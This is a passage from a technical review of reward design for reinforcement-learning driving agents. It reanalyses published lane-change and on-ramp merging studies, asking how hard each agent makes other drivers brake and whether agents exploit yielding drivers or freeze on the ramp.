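| DQN, convolutional network | 4% | 26.1 m/s | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| DQN, plain network | 67% | 22.2 m/s | 2.16 | 1.8 |
| PPO, plain network | 60% | 21.6 m/s | 2.93 | 0.4 |
| PPO, attention network | 94% | 20.0 m/s | 33.3 | 0.06 |
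| LA-RL | 100% | 22.4 m/s | 2.48 | 3.9 |

One DQN agent drove fast and nearly always crashed. The PPO agent with an attention network stayed behind other cars at 20 m/s, the speed at which highway-env's speed reward is zero, and almost never changed lanes. It caused other drivers little trouble, except possibly by slowing them down.

The paper doesn't state whether these agents trained on the simulator's default reward, but if they did, their slow driving is easier to understand. After rescaling, that reward is 0.67 a step for driving at 20 m/s in the leftmost lane and 0.93 at 30 m/s, so an agent can collect most of the available reward by driving slowly and avoiding collisions. A progress reward doesn't have to produce a pushy driver, and how the agent drives seems to depend heavily on the learning algorithm and the network.

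The high crash rates may also reflect short training. LA-RL trained for 40,000 steps. Rachum and colleagues deliberately slowed their agent's training, and it had reached a survival score of only 0.37 after a million steps. If the comparison agents also trained for 40,000 steps, their driving is weak evidence of what the reward favors in the long run. The comparison agents did far worse in denser traffic, completing at most 24% of trials at medium density and 7% at high density. Their average speed means little in those conditions because a crash can end a trial within seconds.

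All of this concerns the agent and the cars it might hit. The paper gives no figure for how hard the cars behind had to brake.

### Rewards for passing others and for keeping them out

Some designers reward overtaking directly. In *Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning Based High-Level Driving Policy Determination*, Min, Kim and Huh (2019) gave their agent 0.5 for each car it overtook. A speed reward already encourages overtaking when the road beyond the slow car is open, but the bonus also encourages it within a slow queue. An agent that moves out of the queue, passes two cars and squeezes back in ends up traveling at the same speed as before, so it gains almost nothing from a speed reward. The bonus gives it 1.0, while the driver it squeezed in front of has to reopen the gap. This effect is inferred from the reward, and measuring it would require counting such maneuvers with and without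 the bonus.

LA-RL's reward for overtaking is more elaborate. At each step, the agent earns 5 times the number of cars it passes, divided by an estimate of the number of cars around it. When cars pass the agent, it loses only 0.5 times their number, divided by the same estimate. With an estimated twenty cars around, passing one earns 0.25 and being passed by one loses 0.025. The agent could in theory gain more than it loses by passing the same car repeatedly, although dropping back would reduce its speed reward and nothing in the results suggests that it did so. A lane change also earns 0.4, but this reward turns negative if the agent weaves too often.

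Another reward, used at Nvidia, treated other drivers' lane changes as failures. In *PredictionNet*, Kamenev, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recordings of real traffic to predict how all the cars in a scene would move, then used it as a simulator. Each episode had three cars: the agent, a car ahead of it, and a neighbor that cut in between them when there was a gap. The agent controlled only its acceleration. Its reward had terms for smoothness and for the distance to the car ahead, and if the neighbor got in, the agent received −1 and the episode ended. A collision carried the same penalty.

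The agent learned to speed up and close the gap. The neighbor got in 2% of the time, compared with 56% for a version of the network that imitated human driving and 88% for an ordinary adaptive cruise control. The number of test episodes is unclear. The caption in the paper refers to 10 test episodes and the text to 10 runs, but ten episodes can't produce a rate of 2%. All the reported percentages are consistent with fifty episodes, for example ten runs of five. If there were fifty, the neighbor got in once with the agent and 28 times with the imitating network, a difference far too large to be luck.

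Kamenev and colleagues describe the blocked maneuvers as aggressive, and some surely were, but the penalty applied to every cut-in. It gave the agent the same reason to block a driver who needed the lane to reach an exit. A policy that is good at blocking cut-ins will also tend to follow closely, since a long gap makes it easier to cut in. The paper doesn't report headways, so how closely the agent followed is unknown.

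In a separate test with a car ahead that braked harshly, the agent learned to keep its speed down. Its failure rate was 0%, against 60% for the imitating network and 100% for the cruise control. No test covered the case that would be most useful to see, in which the agent has just closed the gap to keep another car out and the car ahead then brakes. The learned agent was tested only in simulation. Nvidia's test car drove 530 km on real roads using the prediction network, without the policy that had learned to block.

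### Adding distance, time and constraints

The obvious fix is to add the missing quantities to the reward. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control Based on Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, with reward terms for time to collision (TTC), headway and jerk. The headway term covers the steady tailgating that TTC misses. Their agent follows one car and never changes lanes, so cutting in doesn't arise.

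LA-RL added TTC and distance terms to the reward of an agent that changes lanes, and Shu and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the reward fairly well. They trained their system once with the original highway-env reward and once with their own, keeping the same network and planner. A third version kept the new reward but loosened the planner's safety constraints, which set a minimum distance to the car ahead and to nearby cars in the next lane. The planner incurs a penalty for breaking these constraints, and the loosened version reduced that penalty. Each cell lists the original reward, the new reward, and the new reward with loosened constraints.

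| Road | Trials completed (%) | Mean speed (m/s) | TTC score | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 92.5 / 97.5 / 90.0 | 20.2 / 20.6 / 21.7 | 11.7 / 9.7 / 7.9 | 2.0 / 3.3 / 3.2 |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 85.0 / 92.5 / 87.5 | 20.7 / 20.6 / 21.4 | 9.0 / 9.1 / 8.1 | 12.6 / 9.2 / 5.9 |
| 5 lanes, density 3.0 | 80.0 / 80.0 / 77.5 | 20.1 / 20.6 / 21.2 | 10.8 / 8.9 / 7.8 | 12.5 / 8.3 / 6.9 |

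The new reward did not clearly make the agent keep a safer distance. The TTC score went down on two of the three roads, even though the reward penalized short TTCs. More trials ended without a failure on two roads, but the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests forty trials each. If so, the improvements were two and three trials. Average jerk fell on all three roads, by 1%, 17% and 31%.

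The new terms were also introduced together, so the TTC penalty and the overtaking bonus may have had opposing effects. Predicting behavior from a single term can be misleading, since on the five-lane roads the reward with a bonus for changing lanes produced a third fewer lane changes than the reward without one.

Loosening the constraints had a more consistent effect. The agent drove 3 to 5% faster on every road, its TTC score fell by 11 to 18%, and it completed slightly fewer trials. In this system, the constraints seem to have affected safety more than the reward did. All three versions included them, which may be why changing the reward made so little difference.

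Most of the added terms still protect the agent from the cars it is approaching. The TTC penalty along the road covers the cars ahead in the agent's lane and in the lane it is moving into. The car behind in that new lane affects the reward only if it is nearly alongside, or through a penalty of 0.2 divided by the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle. At 15 m that penalty is 0.013, while the agent can earn 0.4 for the lane change itself.

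In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) take the car behind into account. Their agent, which drives in CARLA, observes the vehicles in front and behind in its own lane and the next one. The reward uses a safe distance, defined as the gap a following car needs to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, allowing for human reaction time. This distance applies both ahead of and behind the agent, so the reward depends partly on whether the driver behind could stop in time.

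Under this definition, the cut-in from the start of the section left less than half the required gap, 20 m instead of about 41 m. With one second to react and both cars able to brake at 6 m/s², a driver at 28 m/s behind an agent at 25 m/s needs 28 m for the reaction and another 13 m for the difference in stopping distances. The rule also doesn't depend on how the simulated driver responds, so IDM's tendency to brake too readily doesn't affect it. It restricts the gap, whereas some merging agents lose reward whenever another car brakes, and others are rewarded partly for their neighbors' outcomes, weighted by social value orientation.

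Yan and colleagues report that their system was substantially safer and more efficient than earlier methods in random two-lane traffic. The gain comes from the whole system, which combines the new reward with up to eleven Q-networks and a rule, also based on safe distance, for choosing among them. A rule like this can block a lane change before anyone has to brake, so it may protect the driver behind even where the reward is too weak to.

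## Merging into dense traffic, where someone else has to brake

The safe-distance rule that Yan and colleagues used on the highway would forbid nearly every merge in slow, dense traffic. If everyone is driving at 7 m/s (25 km/h) and takes one second to react, a 5 m car needs 7 m of space ahead and 7 m behind. That requires a 19 m gap, and rush-hour traffic rarely leaves more than a few meters. An agent that must never make anyone brake could be stuck on the ramp until rush hour ends. A sensible target is therefore to make others brake no more than the merge requires.

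### How much braking a merge requires

Lubars, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging*, simulated this kind of traffic in SUMO. The highway cars were 5 m long and drove at 7 m/s, with gaps of 3.4 to 9 m between them. To merge, the agent generally needed another car to brake at least slightly.

How hard the driver behind has to brake depends on how much time they have. Suppose the gap is 6 m and everyone accepts 3.4 m, the shortest gap in this traffic. The agent's car is 5 m long and needs 3.4 + 5 + 3.4 = 11.8 m, so the driver behind has to drop back 5.8 m. If the other cars hold their speed, braking at a steady rate $a$ for time $t$ opens up a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$.

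| Time to open the gap | Steady braking | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 0.3 m/s² | 5.1 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.7 m/s² | 4.1 m/s |
| 2 s | 2.9 m/s² | 1.2 m/s |

In each case the driver ends up 5.8 m further back, a delay of about 0.8 s at 7 m/s. The agent can't avoid causing that delay if it takes this gap, but it can avoid causing the hard braking in the bottom row by giving more notice. With six seconds' notice, the driver has to brake only a ninth as hard as with two.

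Lubars and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 10 for merging and penalties of 10 for crashing, 0.02 for each 0.2 s time step, and a further amount for its own jerk. The reward had no term for other drivers. In the densest traffic, the best of three trained agents took 25.0 s on average and crashed in 9 of 4,000 trials (0.225%). The comparison planner searched for a collision-free path over the next five seconds and treated the other cars as unaffected by its own movements. It never crashed, but it took 29.8 s and had three times the agent's jerk.

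Lubars and colleagues attribute the agent's time advantage to what it learned about how other drivers react. The advantage shrank to 0.8 s in traffic moving at 15 m/s, where gaps of 13 to 25 m let a car merge with little or no help. This fits their explanation, though less well than it would if the advantage had not been largest, at 6.5 s, in the middle of the three traffic densities. They did not measure how much the other cars braked, so some of the time saved may have come from delaying other drivers.

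### Agents that open their own gap

Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made the traffic so dense that the agent had to create a gap to change lanes before a dead end 5 to 40 m ahead. The main tests had sixty cars on the road, each 4 m long, with 0.5 to 3 m between them.

At every step, the agent earned a reward of 1 for being in the target lane. It lost reward for straying from its desired speed or from the center of that lane, and for rough use of the pedals and steering. Another reward term depended on its lane and its distance from the dead end. The published formula has no penalty for making others brake and no separate penalty for a collision, although a collision ends the episode.

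The other drivers followed a modified Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a cooperativeness between 0 and 1. Each driver watched a strip of road about as wide as the lane. When another vehicle entered the strip, the driver decided every 0.2 s whether to slow down, and the probability of slowing down equaled the driver's cooperativeness. Every driver slowed down for a vehicle directly in front.

| Other drivers | Success, steady traffic | Success, stop-and-go traffic | Time to merge, stop-and-go | Closest distance to another car, stop-and-go |
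|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 90% | 85.5% | 16.4 s | 0.38 m |
| Mixed | 90.5% | 87% | 18.0 s | 0.35 m |
| Aggressive | 87% | 80% | 18.0 s | 0.37 m |

The failures include leaving the road, running out of space and exceeding a 40-second limit as well as collisions, so the collision rate is unknown. The closest distances between cars come from successful trials only. They are alarmingly small, but some cars started only half a meter apart. Nobody measured how much the merging cars made others brake.

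In steady traffic, the type of driver made so little difference that it could be due to chance. Driver type had more effect on a rival planner that used a neural network to predict the other cars' movements. In stop-and-go traffic, that planner succeeded in 99% of trials among cooperative drivers and 81% among aggressive ones, on an easier test that didn't require it to stay in the new lane.

Saxena and colleagues count the agent's insensitivity as a strength, but the driver model may partly explain it. Drivers in the model decide whether to yield five times a second, so a driver with a 0.1 probability of yielding at each decision has a 65% chance of slowing down at least once within two seconds. Even a driver who never chooses to yield will brake once the agent is in front. The trained agent repeatedly edged into the target lane until it found a spot, which reliably made somebody slow down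 in this traffic.

In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019), Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues gave their agent an estimate of how cooperative each driver was. The traffic moved at about 5 m/s, and some gaps were shorter than 2 m. The agent received a reward of 1 for getting 50 m past the merge point and a penalty of 1 for a collision. A discount factor of 0.95 per half-second step made the reward worth more the sooner the agent reached that point.

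Here each driver has a cooperation level $c$ and yields if the agent's time to the merge point is less than $c$ times their own. A driver with $c$ = 0.5 who is 4 s away yields only if the agent is less than 2 s away. At $c$ = 0, the driver ignores the agent until it has passed the merge point, and then brakes for it as any IDM car would.

The agent can't observe $c$. At each step, a filter predicts what every nearby car would do if its driver were fully cooperative ($c$ = 1) and if the driver were not cooperative at all ($c$ = 0). It then updates the probability $\theta$ that the driver is cooperative, given the observed movement $o$:

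$$\theta' = \frac{P(o \mid c=1)\,\theta}{P(o \mid c=1)\,\theta + P(o \mid c=0)\,(1-\theta)}$$

The filter allows for errors of about 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed. Suppose a cooperative driver would brake at 2 m/s² and an uncooperative one would not brake at all. After half a second, the two predictions differ by 1 m/s and 0.25 m. If the car brakes as a cooperative driver would, $\theta$, the estimated probability that the driver is cooperative, rises from 0.5 to 0.63 in that time and reaches 0.89 after two seconds. The agent therefore infers cooperation from braking it has already caused.

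In 1,000 trials, the agent that estimated other drivers' cooperation levels crashed in about 0.6%, compared with 2% for the agent that did not. Its crash rate was roughly the same as that of an agent given the true levels. A planner that assumed everyone would yield was the fastest method but crashed often, and one that assumed nobody would yield timed out most often. Bouton and colleagues drew each driver's cooperation level at random, and they did not break the results down by driver type or report how much the other cars braked.

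### Negotiating with drivers or exploiting them

In the run that Bouton and colleagues illustrate, the agent slows as it approaches the traffic, identifies a cooperative driver after 13 s and has merged by 18 s. This looks like negotiation, because the agent waits to merge until a driver shows that they will let it in.

Under the same driver model, an agent can also make a driver yield by speeding up. Suppose the driver with $c$ = 0.5 is 4 s from the merge point and the agent is 10 m from it. At 4 m/s the agent is 2.5 s away, and the driver carries on. If the agent speeds up to 6 m/s, it is 1.7 s away, and the driver yields. An agent could therefore learn to get a gap by accelerating toward the merge point, and a human driver would probably describe this as being forced to brake. The published results don't show how often the trained agent did this.

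One way to test for exploitation is to change the other drivers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020), Bouton and colleagues trained the other cars too. They first trained an agent to merge among scripted cars, then a second to stay in its lane among scripted cars and copies of the first, and continued in this way up to a fifth. The lane-keeping agents lost reward for collisions and for departing from their desired speed, and received no reward for courtesy.

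The merging agents succeeded in more than 90% of trials whichever mixture of traffic they met, and collided in more than 2%. This suggests that they didn't need all the other drivers to follow preset rules for yielding. However, all of the learned agents chose only a desired speed. The IDM formula converted that speed into acceleration and braked automatically for any car in front, so even the learned drivers, which had no built-in politeness, could not avoid braking for a car that had already pushed in.

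In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) trained a merging agent among drivers with identical settings. It completed 98.5% of test merges without a collision. When each driver had a different headway, top speed and limits on acceleration and braking, the figure fell to 56%. An agent trained in the varied traffic reached 99.3% when tested in it.

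This seems to have happened mainly because the first agent relied on other cars' speeds being predictable, and less because it exploited their brakes. Lin and colleagues retrained the agent several times, each time keeping one setting the same for all drivers, and tested it in fully varied traffic. It succeeded in 94.2% of trials after training with identical braking limits, but in only 65% after training with identical top speeds. The test of braking was mild, though, because the limits varied only between 3.5 and 5.5 m/s² and IDM drivers react instantly.

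Lubars and colleagues' agents were just as sensitive to speed. One trained in traffic moving at 11 m/s crashed in 85.1% of trials at 7 m/s, where the gaps were much smaller, and in 18.8% at 15 m/s, where the gaps were larger and it needed less help from other drivers. Having learned the timing of one particular kind of traffic would explain the crashes at 15 m/s, but exploiting drivers who yield would not.

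On balance, these agents learned when gaps open in the traffic they trained in, including those that open because somebody brakes. Before calling this negotiation, one would want to see what an agent does when it has moved partly into the lane and a driver there keeps going, but the simulated drivers were built to brake at that point.

### Penalties for making others brake

Some merging rewards protect other drivers only indirectly. *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space* (2018) describes an agent that loses more reward the closer it is to the cars at either end of the gap. Distance is a rough substitute for how hard the agent makes others brake, because the penalty for being 10 m ahead of a driver is the same whether that driver is coasting or braking hard.

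Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, penalized hard braking directly. Eight agents shared one policy on two merging roads with speed limits of 15 or 20 m/s. Each agent earned between 5 and 20 for finishing, depending on how cooperative it was set to be, and lost 5 for making another agent brake hard. Each sudden braking within 50 m of the merge point also took 1 from a reward shared by all the agents, because Hu and colleagues hold every agent responsible for bad traffic flow. In this simulator, hard braking is a separate action that slows the car at 4 m/s², so making another agent slow down gently should bring no penalty.

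(A collision cost 5 or 10. The text assigns more responsibility to the merging car, but the printed formula gives the larger penalty to the car with the right of way.)

Hu and colleagues used 100 random scenarios to test several ways of controlling one car. They counted a scenario as a "perfect success" if all the cars finished without any penalty.

| Control of the test car | Success | Perfect success | Mean speed in perfect runs |
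|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 95% | 17.5 m/s |
| First training stage only | 93% | 64% | 13.8 m/s |
| Same rewards, no staged training | 77% | 23% | 15.4 m/s |
| IDM | 80% | 12% | 17.0 m/s |
| IDM with hand-written yielding rules | 94% | 57% | 14.5 m/s |

The difference between the first two columns is the number of scenarios in which someone incurred a penalty but nobody crashed. The full method had 5 of these and plain IDM had 68. The full method was also the fastest, so considerate merging did not slow traffic. The agent from the first training stage had 29, even though it always yielded to traffic on the main road. According to Hu and colleagues, it held up the cars behind it.

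None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the braking penalties. The first stage trained the agent among cars that followed fixed rules, and the shared reward was added only in the second stage, so several things changed at once. The version without staged training had the same rewards but achieved only 23% perfect successes, so the penalties alone were not enough. The full method also had an advantage in the tests because its own policy drove the other cars.

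Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied merging onto a freeway at about 29 m/s. For every 0.1 s in which the first car behind the agent brakes, the agent receives

$$r_b = -0.015 \times \frac{|a_{f1}|}{4.5}$$

where $a_{f1}$ is that car's acceleration in m/s². Added up over time and before discounting, this comes to 0.033 for each meter per second that the driver loses by braking. Slowing down by 9 m/s costs 0.3, whether it takes one second of emergency braking or nine seconds of gentle braking. (The penalty that Isele and colleagues used at intersections has the opposite flaw of counting only duration.)

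When the agent needs a gap of a certain length, this penalty still favors giving the other driver notice. In the dense-traffic example, a driver with six seconds to open the gap slows by 1.9 m/s, for a penalty of 0.06, while a driver with two seconds slows by 5.8 m/s, for a penalty of 0.19. The penalty doesn't count the second car back. It also stops once the agent is 100 m past the merge point, less than four seconds after merging at freeway speed, so it doesn't count any braking that spreads back through the traffic later.

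Lin and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 1 for a successful merge, and they counted a merge as successful however much the main-road cars had braked. They varied only the penalty on the agent's own jerk and tested each setting in about 19,000 merges. The agent merged ahead of the following car more than 80% of the time and rarely stopped. A small jerk penalty reduced jerk by 73% without causing collisions, but larger ones led to crashes because the agent didn't brake or accelerate enough. The agent was also penalized when the following car braked, but the researchers kept that penalty fixed and reported no figures for the braking, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

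The later studies don't fill this gap. *Co-Optimization of On-Ramp Merging and Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicle Power Split* (2022) kept the weight of 0.015, aiming to keep traffic flowing and protect the follower. It also left the follower's speed out of the target speed, which avoided a feedback loop in the 2019 reward. That reward encouraged the agent to match the average speed of the cars ahead and behind, so if the follower braked, the agent had a reason to slow down too, which could make the follower brake again.

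*Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added a "congestion reward" to limit the congestion the agent causes by merging. Lin and colleagues reused the follower penalty in their 2024 study, but the settings they varied one at a time were all traffic settings. A direct test of the penalty would be to train the same agent with and without it and compare how hard the follower brakes.

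### Whether a considerate agent would ever merge

An agent might avoid these penalties by never merging, depending on how the penalty for the gentlest possible merge compares with the reward for finishing. In the 2019 reward function by Lin and colleagues, making the follower brake from 29 m/s to a standstill carries a penalty of 0.97. A successful merge has a reward of 1, while stopping on the ramp ends the episode with a penalty of 0.5, a difference of 1.5 before discounting and the smaller terms. The reward function therefore favors merging even if the follower has to stop completely, so the braking penalty won't keep the agent on the ramp, but it may also be too weak to deter merges that force others to brake hard.

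Hu and colleagues use a much stronger penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9 per 0.2 s step, even the highest finishing reward of 20 is worth less than 5 to an agent more than 2.6 s from the end. On its individual reward alone, such an agent would do better never to finish than to finish by making one car brake hard. Yet the full method succeeded in all 100 scenarios, probably because a merge that causes only gentle braking avoids the penalty. Unlike a penalty on all braking, a threshold like this separates necessary braking from excessive braking.

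Agents can also freeze when their reward contains no penalty for making others brake. Bouton and colleagues' 2019 agent had no such penalty, but it learned to stay still on the ramp when they trained it directly in dense traffic. Its early attempts to merge presumably ended in crashes, which scored −1, while doing nothing scored 0. They solved the problem by training the agent in lighter traffic first.

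A strict limit on how hard the follower may brake is more likely to cause freezing than a penalty for that braking. Saxena and colleagues also tested cars controlled by IDM and MOBIL, and these cars rarely even started to change lanes. With gaps of at most 3 m, an IDM follower would almost always have to brake harder than MOBIL allows, and the limit stays the same however long the merging car waits.

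Giving other drivers' interests a very large weight can also make an agent stand still. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that the agent did this at intersections when the weight was highest, and an on-ramp experiment with social value orientation varied the same kind of weight. An agent rewarded for the average speed of all traffic may even earn the most reward by blocking the ramp.

Some designers therefore penalize waiting as well. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalizes queues on both the main road and the acceleration lane, where merging cars pick up speed. A second penalty grows as a merging car nears the end of that lane. Counting both queues makes sense because an agent that yields to traffic on the main road can still hold up the cars behind it on the ramp.

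Agents in recent studies still often fail to merge. In the densest traffic tested in *CARGO* (2026), the new method raised the success rate from 18.67% to 31%, and many trials ended with neither a collision nor a merge. An agent can have a low crash rate in such a test just by staying on the ramp.

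## An on-ramp experiment that varied the weight on surrounding cars

Lin and colleagues never trained their merging agent without its penalty for making the follower brake, so the penalty's effect is unknown. Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, came closer to such a test by training three versions of a merging agent, each with a different weight on the outcomes of the cars around it.

The weight is a social value orientation (SVO), a measure from psychology of how much a person values other people's outcomes compared with their own. It is expressed as an angle φ, and the reward weights the agent's own utility by cos φ and the utility of others by sin φ. At φ = 0 only the agent's own utility counts, at π/4 (45°) both utilities have the same weight, and at π/2 (90°) only the utility of others counts.

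### The two utilities

Poots defines the utilities as

$$U_{\text{own}} = \tfrac{1}{13}\,v - \tfrac{4}{13}\max(v - v_{\text{lead}},\,0)$$

$$U_{\text{others}} = \tfrac{15}{389}\,g - \tfrac{6}{13}\,c - \tfrac{8}{13}\max(v_{\text{trail}} - v,\,0)$$

where $v$ is the agent's speed, and $v_{\text{lead}}$ and $v_{\text{trail}}$ are the speeds of the cars ahead of it and behind it in the highway lane. The gap it merges into has length $g$, and $c$ is its distance from the center of that gap. Poots sets $c$ to zero if the agent has more than 40 m clear at both ends.

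The agent's own utility rises with speed until it matches the car ahead. Above that speed, each extra meter per second earns 1/13 and costs 4/13. The other formula assumes that the drivers ahead and behind want the agent to pick a large gap, enter it in the middle, and travel at least as fast as the car behind. The reward combines the two:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{before the merging lane}\\ -20 & \text{after a crash}\\ U_{\text{own}}\cos\varphi + U_{\text{others}}\sin\varphi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

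If the agent merges at 24 m/s into a 60 m gap, 3 m from the gap's center, while the cars at both ends drive at 26 m/s, its own utility is 1.85. The other cars' utility is 2.31 for the size of the gap, minus 1.38 for the agent's position and 1.23 for the speed difference, which leaves −0.30. The combined utility of the merge is therefore 1.85 at φ = 0, 1.09 at π/4 and −0.30 at π/2. Merging one meter off center lowers the other cars' utility by as much as 12 m of gap length raises it.

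The reward depends on speeds and positions. Neither formula measures braking, so the agent gets no penalty if the car behind has to brake hard after a merge. Merging into a large gap also counts as a benefit to the other drivers, although the driver behind would probably rather have kept the gap. Without the term for this benefit, the others' utility could never rise above zero, and an agent trained only on that utility would have no reason to merge.

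### What happened in 100 merges per setting

In the SUMO traffic simulator, the agent entered a 75 m ramp at 13 m/s and then had a 200 m merging lane beside a two-lane highway, where IDM traffic had a desired speed of about 26 m/s. Half the drivers in the right lane were uncooperative during training and a quarter during testing. SUMO took over the driving once the center of the agent's car crossed into the highway lane. Each column in the table covers 100 merges in medium traffic.

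| | φ = 0 (self only) | φ = π/4 (both) | φ = π/2 (others only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| TTC to the car ahead under 10 s | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| TTC to the car behind under 10 s | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Badly placed in the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |

A conflict here means that at least one car, possibly the agent's own, braked hard. Poots concludes that ignoring the surrounding drivers led to dangerous, individualistic merging and that the middle setting was the best of the three.

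The difference in conflicts is suggestive but could be luck. If the agents at φ = 0 and π/4 had the same underlying conflict rate, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). For a 7 to 2 split, the probability is 17%. One collision against none is no evidence of a difference in collision rates. The middle agent also had no collisions in 200 further merges in lighter and heavier traffic, but its total of 300 merges without a collision is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

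The differences in gap position are more convincing. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 19 to 6 only about 1% of the time, and one as uneven as 36 to 6 far less often. But these calculations account only for chance in the test merges. Poots reports one set of results for each angle, and a second training run at the same angle might have produced an agent that behaved differently.

He also defines a merge as badly placed if the agent's distance from the center of the gap exceeds half the gap's length, which is impossible for a car inside the gap. He may have used the difference between the space ahead and the space behind, in which case the row counts merges with more than three times as much space on one side as on the other. The columns are still comparable if he measured them all in the same way.

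His text and table also disagree about TTC for the middle agent. The text gives 3% for the car behind and 0% for the car ahead, and the table reverses them. The table is probably right, since a second table repeats its figures. If the text is right, the selfish agent had a short TTC to the car behind in 5 merges and the middle agent in 3, too small a difference to be meaningful.

Either way, a TTC just under 10 s is hardly a near miss. If a car at 26 m/s is 46 m behind an agent at 21.4 m/s, the TTC is 10 s and the driver needs to brake at only 0.23 m/s². The average merging speeds may be better evidence of the burden on others. A driver travelling at 26 m/s would have to slow by 4.6 m/s to match the selfish agent, 1.9 m/s to match the middle one and 1.3 m/s to match the one that counted only others, unless the agent's car sped up first.

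### Why the selfish agent merged slowly

The selfish agent was the slowest of the three, so it did not gain speed at the expense of other drivers. The short ramp doesn't explain its lower speed, because the agent can accelerate at 3 m/s², which is enough to get from 13 to almost 25 m/s before the merging lane begins.

The reward formula is one possible explanation. Taken literally, it gives the agent a reward at every 0.1 s step in the merging lane. An agent that drives the full 200 m at a constant speed $v$ spends $2000/v$ steps there and receives $v/13$ on each, so its total is about 154 at any speed. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step, the total is 105 at 24.1 m/s and 100 at 21.4 m/s, so driving faster still adds little. Merging early would also reduce the total, because the rewards would stop.

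The training results fit a single reward on merging much better than a reward at every step. At φ = π/4, the average reward per episode settled at about 3. Merging at 24.1 m/s into the center of an 80 m gap, ahead of a car at 26 m/s, would give a reward of 2.7, and 80 m was about the average gap in the training traffic. If the agent were rewarded at every step, the speed term alone would add 1.3 each time, and the total would pass 3 within a third of a second unless penalties canceled it out.

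A simpler explanation is that the agent's own utility hardly rewards speed. Merging at 24.1 instead of 21.4 m/s raises it by 0.21, and one extra percentage point of crash risk would cancel that gain. If the car behind is doing 26 m/s, the same increase in speed raises the others' utility by 1.66. The combined reward for merging faster is therefore 0.21 at φ = 0, 1.32 at π/4 and 1.66 at π/2. The measured speeds rise in the same order.

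Discounting further weakens the selfish agent's incentive. If it has to wait 1.2 s longer to merge at the higher speed, the discount cancels the gain.

This makes the selfish agent a poor stand-in for the agents in earlier sections that earned most of their reward from speed or from finishing quickly. Its behavior suggests that an agent can make things worse for other drivers without benefiting itself, simply because its reward gives it no reason to take care. Measuring how much a strong progress reward would add to this harm would require raising the weight on the agent's own speed.

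The agent that counted only others (φ = π/2) had no penalty for driving faster than the car ahead, because Poots included that penalty only in the agent's own utility. This agent had a short TTC to the car ahead in 9% of merges, and it braked hard in four of its seven conflicts. The driver ahead also has an interest in the penalty, because that driver could be rear-ended.

The agent's poor placement is harder to explain, since the penalty for being off center was at its largest. The agent may have chosen gaps with more than 40 m clear on both sides, where the reward doesn't depend on position, but Poots doesn't report the gap lengths.

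### Highway cars that make room for someone else

In RACE-SM, the learning agent is the merging car. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) instead studied four learning cars that are already on the highway and can help another car merge. The learning cars share the road with twenty simulated human drivers who follow very closely, with a desired headway of 0.5 s. If the merging car fails to merge, it hits a barrier at the end of the ramp, because no car in the simulation can stop.

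The reward uses the same angle φ. The part of the reward for other cars includes quantities such as the speed of nearby cars, with closer cars weighted more heavily, and a bonus when the merge succeeds. Toghi and colleagues note that the bonus affects training about ten times as much as the other terms. In practice, the agents therefore mostly learn to get one particular car onto the highway.

When all four learning cars were altruistic, 12.2% of merges failed and cars traveled an average of 334 m per episode. When only one was, 74.4% of merges failed and the average distance was 269 m. The researchers designed the situation so that no car could open the gap alone, so these figures aren't estimates of how often merges would fail on a real road. They do illustrate that the benefit of an altruistic reward can depend on how many other cars have one.

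Making room for the merging car also delays other drivers. In one illustrated episode, a learning car slows down, holding up everyone behind it, and then changes lanes to make space. Toghi and colleagues raise this objection and answer that both human-driven and autonomous cars traveled further on average than they did when the agents were selfish. Some of that gain probably comes from avoiding crashes, and the average can rise even if the drivers directly behind the learning car are worse off.

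In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), the same group (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues) gave its agents separate reward weights for other autonomous cars and for human drivers. When the reward included only other autonomous cars, an autonomous car merged in almost all attempts, but a human driver failed in most. Adding a weight on human drivers let the human merge in most episodes too.

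The size of the weight also affected how the helping car made room for the merging car. With a large weight on human drivers, it slowed down and stayed in front of the following traffic until the merging car was safely in. With a smaller weight, it braked briefly, then sped up and passed the merging car. The merge succeeded both ways, and the helping car lost less distance with the smaller weight. Giving others too much weight reduced traffic flow overall.

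Even when the reward took surrounding cars into account, the crash rate depended heavily on the network design. In the most varied test episodes, it ranged from 4.8% to 78.9% across four designs.

### Letting a pedestrian cross

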